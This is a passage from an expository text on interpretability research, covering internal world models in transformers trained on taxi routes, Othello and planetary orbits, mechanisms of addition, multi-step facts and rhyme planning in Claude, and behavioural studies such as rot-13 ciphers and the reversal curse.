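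The model keeps track of the taxi by updating earlier positions, not by adding up all the turns since the start. When Beckmann and colleagues deleted the position information at earlier tokens, the share of correctly identified positions fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept it for only the last six tokens, the share was 91.7%. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect.

A second mechanism, called the goal compass, represents the direction of the destination as an angle on a circle. Changing this angle made the taxi travel in the new direction, with a typical error of 18°. When the compass was deleted, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but only 23% of rides to the most distant destinations arrived, down from 94%. This network's ability to make legal turns is therefore separate from its ability to head for the destination, and a test of legality measures only the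 first.

### How a good map produces bad routes

The residual stream contains 1,600 numbers, so the features of more than 4,500 intersections can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this kind of overlapping storage superposition. It means that a strong signal for one intersection also produces a weaker signal for others. If the true intersection has strength s and another feature has a cosine of c with it, the other gets a reading of c × s, and the true one leads by

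s × (1 − c)

With c = 0.65, the lead is 140 at a strength of 400, but only 70 at a strength of 200. A random disturbance that is harmless at 400 can therefore put the wrong intersection ahead at 200.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the start and destination were typically nine moves apart in training, but 32 apart on the rides used to reconstruct the map. They also report that the position signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides meet these conditions, compared with 5.4% on the test rides, and 57% of the rides that left the street network did so at such positions.

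Many of the resulting mix-ups do no harm. The model is most likely to confuse intersections that allow the same turns, because their features are similar. It can then work out where it is from the preceding positions. An illegal turn becomes likely when the true intersection's signal is so weak that the signal for an intersection with different streets dominates. To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues removed all activity in the position directions except the true intersection's signal. This eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability of illegal turns, depending on the type of failure.

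The compression test's name is misleading, because a model can fail the test even when it has the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed, and in every pair the model had the correct position at the end of both routes. The failures arose in the continuations after that point. A pair passes only if the model accepts all of 30 sampled continuations, which contain about 2,500 tokens in total for distant destinations. When they kept the routes the same and moved only the destination, the share of pairs that passed fell from 98% at one to four moves away to 17% at more than 60.

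Several of the original conclusions still hold. A model can predict legal turns almost perfectly yet be unreliable on unfamiliar routes, and neither group disputes that the model produced bad routes. Vafa and colleagues also defined recovering a map by behaviour, so a model has recovered a map only if it accepts every valid route and no invalid ones. By that definition, the random-walk model has not recovered Manhattan. But the inference from a chaotic reconstructed map to a chaotic map inside the model does not hold, because the reconstruction combined an accurate map with frequent errors about where the taxi was on it.

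### Predicting orbits without predicting forces

In the case of planets, two different internal models could predict the data equally well. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and the planet that depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

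F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues asked in their 2025 paper whether a transformer trained on orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned every coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what the model learns from a small amount of further training, or fine-tuning. In a simple case, a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 sequences labelled by their final position, and check its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.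 If the model relies on the position, its predictions for the two sequences above should always agree, while its predictions for sequences with different endpoints should often differ. They call this test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples.

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer pretrained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than a transformer without that pretraining, which scored 0.71 and 0.84.

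This result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT because the two tests measure different things. The interventions tested whether a network uses a representation of the board for the task it has learned, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it uses that representation to learn something new. In the Othello version of the probe, every board gets a random label, which is not a simple function of the individual squares. A network with a perfect linear code for each square might learn these labels no more easily than any other network, so the low scores are only weak evidence that a representation of the board is missing.

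In a more informative experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. Pretraining on next moves seems to favour information that determines which moves are legal. This also fits the taxi model, which stores intersections that allow the same turns close together.

For the planets, the labels were simple functions of positions, velocities and masses, and the orbit model again did poorly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases did well on the same data when given the true positions, velocities and masses.

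In a larger version with about 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so they also gave the model two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. These results show that the model's predictions followed no single simple law. The formulas themselves are not laws the model had learned, since such a program will produce some formula even for a jumble of errors.

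### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from details of the design. Cutting space into 7,000 tokens gives neighbouring positions unrelated embeddings at the start of training, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. The original network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from its embeddings with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate distances make it hard for a network to calculate a force that depends on distance.

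In small experiments with a point moving back and forth on a line, the missing part of the R² followed a simple rule,

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of position tokens and D the number of tokens in the training data. Going from 1,024 position tokens to 128 makes the error about 16 times smaller.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse. These are the approximate R² values:

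| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

In the units of Liu and colleagues, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 accelerates towards the sun at a rate of 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. Suppose the planet is at (1, 0) now and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Without any force, it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) by the next step. The acceleration of (−1, 0) adds (−0.04, 0), so the prediction is (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. A network given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it. Liu and colleagues found that networks given more past positions also made better long-range predictions,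 since a long stretch of path is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favour Newton's method in these networks.

The result for two positions is less impressive than it looks, because rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions. A network that receives the previous and current positions and outputs the next will almost inevitably contain the force in a form that a linear probe can read. The conditions of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are meant to exclude such cases. The ellipse is the better finding, because its size and shape don't follow from the next position in this way.

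Liu and colleagues, however, simplified the problem to one planet, a sun of constant mass and a single time step, and they did not repeat the force experiment on the original network. Their explanation is plausible for that network, but they haven't shown that it represents orbits as ellipses.

### An unreliable map and no map

A model that makes an illegal turn may have a good map but the wrong position on it, or it may have no map at all. To tell which, Beckmann and colleagues supplied the correct position by adding the true intersection's feature to the stream after every move. The share of test rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. They had added only the position, so the information about which turns are legal there must already have been in the network.

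The repair only partly worked on the other tests. Success on detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so more than half of the shortfall remained on both. Weak position signals are a large part of the problem, but either this repair is too crude or the model has other faults.

The models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes are much closer to having no map. Changing a model's internal representation of the taxi's position worked reliably for only about 15–17% of intersections, and probes for the next intersection were right in 12–24% of cases. These models do have a working goal compass, which may be most of what a driver needs on a direct route. Relying on it would explain why a few detours ruin their directions. It is less certain how badly they track their position, because averaged features identified the intersection only about 20% of the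 time, while the trained probe of Vafa and colleagues was right over 90% of the time.

A more reliable model doesn't necessarily have a better map. A random-walk model with a much narrower stream, of 384 numbers, completed 96.7% of the test rides without an illegal turn, compared with 91.5% for the large model. It also confused intersections about a third as often, but its map was no more accurate.

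Nobody has yet tried a similar repair on the orbit models, so the evidence for the ellipses comes only from probes. If a network predicts a planet's path by continuing an ellipse, changing the ellipse's size or shape in its internal numbers should make it predict positions along the new ellipse.

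## Addition, two-step facts and rhymes inside large language models

The networks that learned Othello, taxi routes or planetary orbits were each trained on one kind of data for one task. A model trained on general text has to handle recipes, contracts, computer code and sums, and researchers usually can't say in advance what its internal numbers should represent. Several groups have still traced how such models get from a question to an answer. Most of the questions were very easy, because the researchers wanted to know how the models found the answers, not whether they could.

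### Attribution graphs

A single unit in a language model's feed-forward layers often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the units hard to study individually. The likely reason is superposition, which also made the taxi model confuse intersections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a substitute for the feed-forward layers with far more units, which they call features. Training pushes the substitute to reproduce the original layers' output while keeping nearly all features at zero. Only about a hundred are active at any one token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas.

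On a given prompt, the researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.4 from a "state" feature and 0.1 from everything else (the numbers are invented). Its total input is 3.5, 86% of it from "Dallas". An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. A program removes the weak contributions, typically leaving a tenth of the features, which still explain 80% of the behaviour. The graph can still have tens of thousands of connections, so people group similar features by hand.

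In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method, using a substitute with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples all come from that quarter, and they say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

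Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute on a small 18-layer model, leaving out tokens that the model got wrong or found very easy. When the substitute replaced the feed-forward layers, the top prediction matched the original's in only 50% of cases. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms, and the same output doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. The graphs also take the attention weights from the original model as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. When Claude completes "the opposite of small", an important step seems to depend on how those attention weights are computed, which the graphs leave out.

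A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which the researchers test by weakening or strengthening groups of features in the original model. They trust changes in the output most, because some effects on intermediate features follow automatically from how they intervene.

### Two paths to 95

When Claude adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other computes only the last digit. A feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

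Why there should be a feature for the pair 6 and 9 follows from how the units work. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Its total for a + b is therefore g(a) + h(b), where g and h depend on the weights, and

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so a unit that responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3 also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This means no unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without an intermediate step. In Claude, this step consists of features for particular pairs of digits, which Lindsey and colleagues call look-up table features. They say Claude has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

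Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, for 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91, so the pattern may be partly luck. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size path and did not affect the last digit.

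A store of complete sums would not need a separate last digit. It also would not help outside arithmetic, where the feature for 6 and 9 is sometimes active. One example is an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Another example is a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. Claude has to work out from the context that it should add and which numbers to add, and then it apparently uses the same small table as for "36 + 59 =".

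The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, the method taught at school. The graph for this prompt contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think that Claude learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, and that gradient descent separately found its method for adding. If so, a chatbot's account of its own method is poor evidence about that method, whether the account sounds like reasoning or like recall.

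### Many narrow rules

Large language models have enough capacity to store the answers to small addition problems. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible results, so a complete table takes up at most about 76,000 bits. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so about 21,000 parameters could hold the table, and the models in question have billions. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out whether they use such a table.

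In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied all four basic operations in four openly available models, including Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They found that about 200 feed-forward units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. They then plotted when each unit was active. For example, one unit active in the problem 226 − 68 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder. They could assign 91% of the important units to simple rules of this kind.

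No rule is enough by itself, but a few crude ones can single out a number. Here is how it could work for 226 − 68, with the first rule from Llama and two invented ones:

| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| result between 150 and 180 | | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| result between 120 and 160 | +1 | +1 | +1 | |
| result ends in 8 | +1 | | +1 | +1 |
| total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", the phrase other researchers have used for Othello-GPT. To check that the model uses these rules to produce its answers, they switched off all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The drop should be only partial if every answer depends on several rules. In a second test on Pythia, they selected units whose rules applied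 to a particular problem. Switching off 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number chosen at random from the important units reduced it much less.

The problems that Llama got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than those it got right, but the rules contributed less to the correct answer's score. For example, a unit for even numbers might stay inactive for some even numbers. We would expect such errors from rules that training has fitted approximately, rather than from a table with missing entries.

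The rules also developed gradually. In Pythia, they already explained most of the arithmetic at step 23,000 of training, the earliest point with good results. More of the final units took on their roles over the remaining 120,000 steps. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier method, so there seems to have been no switch like the one in clock arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

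Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a slightly newer Llama, and came to a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is how far one has to count to get once around the circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. To add, they propose, the models turn the circles as the small network for clock arithmetic does. For 36 + 59 the angles are:

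| T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The position on the line then determines whether the answer is 95 or 195. In principle the largest circle and the line would be enough, but the smaller circles make the answer less sensitive to noise.

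In their main test, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the helix for the right one. If the model uses the helix, the score of the right answer should go up. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real internal numbers. Nine numbers describe the helix, and using the nine directions along which the real internal numbers vary most instead raised the score by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so a flexible formula alone doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse than the nine directions on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

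In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the trigonometric formulas from clock arithmetic, but they could not isolate that step. They also say this method may be only one of several that a model combines.

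### Where the two accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same units. If a unit is most active when the sum ends in 5 and a little less active when it ends in 4 or 6, Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a rule about results, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as a unit that reads the circle with T = 10. In both accounts, the answer is the number that fits several partial descriptions, and the model does not look up finished sums.

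The two accounts differ on whether the model represents the sum itself before it answers. With a bag of rules, it doesn't have to, because each unit can raise the scores of its own set of answers. On the helix account, the model must first represent the sum in a form that all the later layers read. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier work on waves in number representations, and they consider these waves only part of a more complicated mechanism.

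Later findings partly support each side. Ameisen and colleagues say that Claude's paths broadly agree with the bag-of-heuristics account, and features for particular pairs of digits look more like rules than trigonometry. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units to add months, hours and plain numbers, and represents the sum with waves. This is hard to reconcile with a collection of unrelated rules, at least in this model.

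So the two accounts may describe different stages, with narrow rules combining the inputs and waves representing the result. This would also explain why the trigonometric step has been so hard to find. It's only a guess, because the evidence comes from different models, which need not all add in the same way. Gemma 2 9B, for example, receives each digit as a separate token and must put the digits together first.

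Whichever account is right, the models add less reliably than a pocket calculator. Llama-3.1-8B got 98% of the two-digit sums right and GPT-J only 80.5%. A correct general procedure or a complete table would get all of them right.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model might also work in two steps, or it might have memorised something close to the whole sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in Claude. In their graph of the model's computation, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

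Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Claude name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers then gave Claude the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a memorised sentence about Dallas, changing the features for the state should have made no difference. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked, but needed a stronger intervention.

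Each of the two steps may well be a look-up, the first finding the state for a city and the second finding the capital for that state. But a single table can't use the result of one look-up as the key for the other. Chaining the look-ups this way saves storage. For 1,000 cities and ten questions about the states they are in, a table of complete answers needs 10,000 entries. Two chained tables need only 1,500, with 1,000 entries giving the state for each city and 500 giving the ten answers for each of the 50 states.

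### Rhyme words before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

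Those features affected how the line ended. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change at any other token had no effect.

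"Rabbit" may have become a candidate because it goes best with carrots and "grab it", which would be a fairly ordinary association. But the feature also influences earlier words in the line. It makes "like" more probable, because "like a starving" leads up to a rabbit, and suppressing it changes that transition to one that suits "habit". A model that picked each word only for its fit with the words so far would not be expected to do this.

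Planning of this kind is compatible with training on next-token prediction. Human poets often choose the rhyme first, so a good guess at the rhyme makes the middle of the line easier to predict. The networks that tracked hidden states had also learned to keep information that would matter only several tokens later. Claude may not always plan, though. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude had no plan in the others, or the substitute model had no features for it.

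### Swapping words that the model never writes

One Dallas and one rabbit don't show how common such intermediate steps are. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested them on larger sets of prompts and on newer Claude models, with a simpler tool. They take the residual stream h in a middle layer, multiply it by a matrix J and then apply the transformer's usual last step:

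scores for all tokens = softmax(W · LN(J · h))

J describes how a small change in the stream at that layer changes the final stream, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the stream that tends to make the model write that token, either immediately or later in the text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" gets a high score in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the stream unchanged. For example, if "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" of 1, they would become 1 and 5. After the swap, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

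On 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a randomly chosen one produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the "spider" direction worked only because it contained a bit of "8". Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, typically by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has the answer.

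The method also gave similar results for rhymes and sums. Sonnet 4.5 ended a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already had a high score at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token produced "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the scores first, followed by 42 and then 49 in later layers.

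Another experiment tested whether different calculations can use the same intermediate word. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about its capital, its language and its continent, and the answers changed to match China each time. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, and 101 did when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The models may calculate with small numbers in another form, or the direction for a number word may not match the number itself well.

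Some behaviour didn't depend on these directions. In one test, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must therefore hold information about the language in more than one form, and writing Spanish doesn't require the form it uses to answer questions about Spanish.

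Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for the intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions and split each probe into two parts. The part made of word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the word directions later on. A probe can therefore read a concept mostly from numbers that contribute little to the answer.

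The tool has a direction only for concepts that are a single token, and a swap can fail either because the model had no intermediate step or because the tool missed it. Claude's parameters aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same models, but they can try the method on open ones. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model.

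### From the answer back to the corpus

If a model retrieves an answer, some document in its training data should have supplied it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked for those documents. They studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 that required simple mathematics. The smaller model did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

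The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how much less probable the answer becomes. With millions of documents this is impossible, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect from slopes:

influence = (slopes of the answer's log-probability) · H⁻¹ (slopes of the document's log-probability)

Without H⁻¹, this would be the overlap that carried training on "the cat" over to "the kitten". A document has a large influence if learning it changes the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. H describes how the slopes change as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ corrects for that. To check the estimate, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller dataset and retrained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

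They ranked 5 million documents, with 2.5 billion tokens in total, by their influence on each answer, and searched the top 500 for the answer itself. For the mathematical questions, it also counted if the steps appeared in separate documents, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. This is how often they found it:

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
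| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure.

A missing answer means little if the documents never contained it. This is a problem for the slope questions and equations, because few texts use the same numbers. The arithmetic questions are better evidence, because for 13 of the 20, a search of only part of the collection found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500. The smaller model could have learned these results from those documents, but the documents had little influence on its answers.

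The influential documents often contained the method. A formula or piece of code for calculating slopes was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers were different. Most of the factual questions didn't show this pattern, nor did most of the control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation. The similarity seems to come partly from the layout of the worked steps, but more from the method.

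This fits a model that recalls facts from particular texts but learns procedures from many. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a small sample of the corpus, so the models may have relied on rare texts outside that sample that contained the answers. They consider this unlikely for such easy arithmetic, partly because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant. Their estimate of influence also covers only the feed-forward parameters, treats attention as fixed, and leaves out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. The finding doesn't apply to every mathematical question, since Ruis and colleagues expect that a model may simply retrieve the answer to a problem that appears often enough in the corpus.

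## Behaviour on ciphers, causal questions and unsolved problems

Interventions require access to a model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. Outsiders can still learn something from a model's answers by asking questions where the most common wording is the wrong answer, or where no text contains the answer.

### A cipher that needs 26 entries

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, S moves from position 19 to 32, which wraps around to 6, or F. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The message can be decoded by shifting each letter back or by looking it up in a table with 26 entries. Neither method depends on what the message says, so one sentence should be no harder to decode than another.

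In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely ones. The likely sentences were real ones from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make the unlikely sentences, the researchers had another language model replace some of the words with unlikely words that kept the grammar intact ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled everything except the first and last words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?").

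The gap between 51% and 13% looks smaller when measured per letter. Each of the three example sentences has 35 letters. If a single wrong letter spoils the answer and errors are independent, getting 51% of such sentences right requires 98.1% accuracy per letter, and getting 13% right requires 94.3%. GPT-4 can't have been looking up whole stored messages either, because no corpus contains the shuffled sentences and it still got about one in eight of them right. But something other than the cipher was influencing its answers.

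McCoy and colleagues had predicted the effect from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a message, given the cipher text, is proportional to

P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

For the correct message the first factor is 1, and for every other message it is 0, so the second factor shouldn't matter. It starts to matter as soon as a model is slightly unsure what the letters stand for. One test sentence said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". In rot-13 the two words differ by one letter, "punagrq" and "punatrq". With invented numbers, the calculation could go like this:

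| | chanted | changed |
|---|---|---|
| fit with the cipher text | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| relative probability of the sentence | 1 | 200 |
| product | 0.98 | 4 |
| resulting probability | 20% | 80% |

Anyone reading smudged handwriting does much the same, and it usually helps. Here it overrules a nearly perfect reading of the letters.

### Common shifts and rare ones

A cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places is no harder to decode than one that shifts by 13, but it is over 100 times rarer in web text, where people use the shift of 13 (rot-13) to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. A general method of shifting letters would work for every shift, so GPT-4 seems to have had something closer to three separate tables. Given a message with a shift of 10 about a doctor of humanities who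 founded a university, it answered with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this if a model can't read the cipher text at all, because its answer then depends only on how probable each message is in the first place.

Claude 3 handled some of the rare shifts well, so it may have had a more general method, although it too did particularly well with a shift of 13. Models also did better on the more familiar versions of other tasks. GPT-4 was reasonably good at calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at calculating (7/5)x + 31, which is not a standard conversion. All five models in the study were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text.

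McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step improved its decoding considerably, but it still did better with likely sentences and common shifts. They didn't give the tasks to people, who also do better on familiar ones, but they suspect that the difference would be smaller for people.

The results only partly fit the idea that GPT-4 looks up stored text. A strict table of sentences would have failed on all the shuffled ones, while a general procedure would have worked equally well for any shift or sentence. GPT-4's behaviour fell between the two. It resembles how smaller models add, which other researchers found to rely on collections of narrow rules.

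### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of reasoning before answering. If the preference for likely text comes from next-token prediction, this further training might have removed it. McCoy and the same colleagues repeated part of the study in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024).

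The new model, o1-preview, was much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. OpenAI hides the model's chain of reasoning but reports its length, which gives a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, the reasoning tended to be longer when the answer was unlikely.

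The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared in o1-preview. It got 100% right when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, though this took far more reasoning tokens. Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, the model was again clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. A cipher shift of 12 was about as easy for it as 13 when the message was a likely sentence, but harder when the message was unlikely.

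So reinforcement learning weakened both effects without removing either. Since o1-preview was an early reasoning model and is now two years old, its scores are a poor guide to the size of the effects in current models. Many chatbots can also write and run a short program that decodes any sentence with any shift equally well. McCoy and colleagues noticed this in a version of GPT-4 that could run code. A perfect score from such a system shows that the model recognised the task and wrote the right program, but not whether the network could have shifted the letters itself.

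### Facts that work in one direction

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a different failure in 2023, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is", even though the second fact follows from the first. They trained models on statements about invented people and asked existing models about celebrities. The existing models could often name a celebrity's mother but were much worse at naming the celebrity when given the mother's name.

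This is unsurprising given how training works. Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The composer of *Night Ferry* is Ada Lindqvist" (an invented example). Gradient descent on this sentence raises the score of "Ada" after a context that mentions *Night Ferry*. To answer "What did Ada Lindqvist compose?", the model needs a higher score for "Night" after a context that mentions Ada Lindqvist. The update improves that second score only to the extent that the two predictions share parameters, and the loss doesn't require them to share many.

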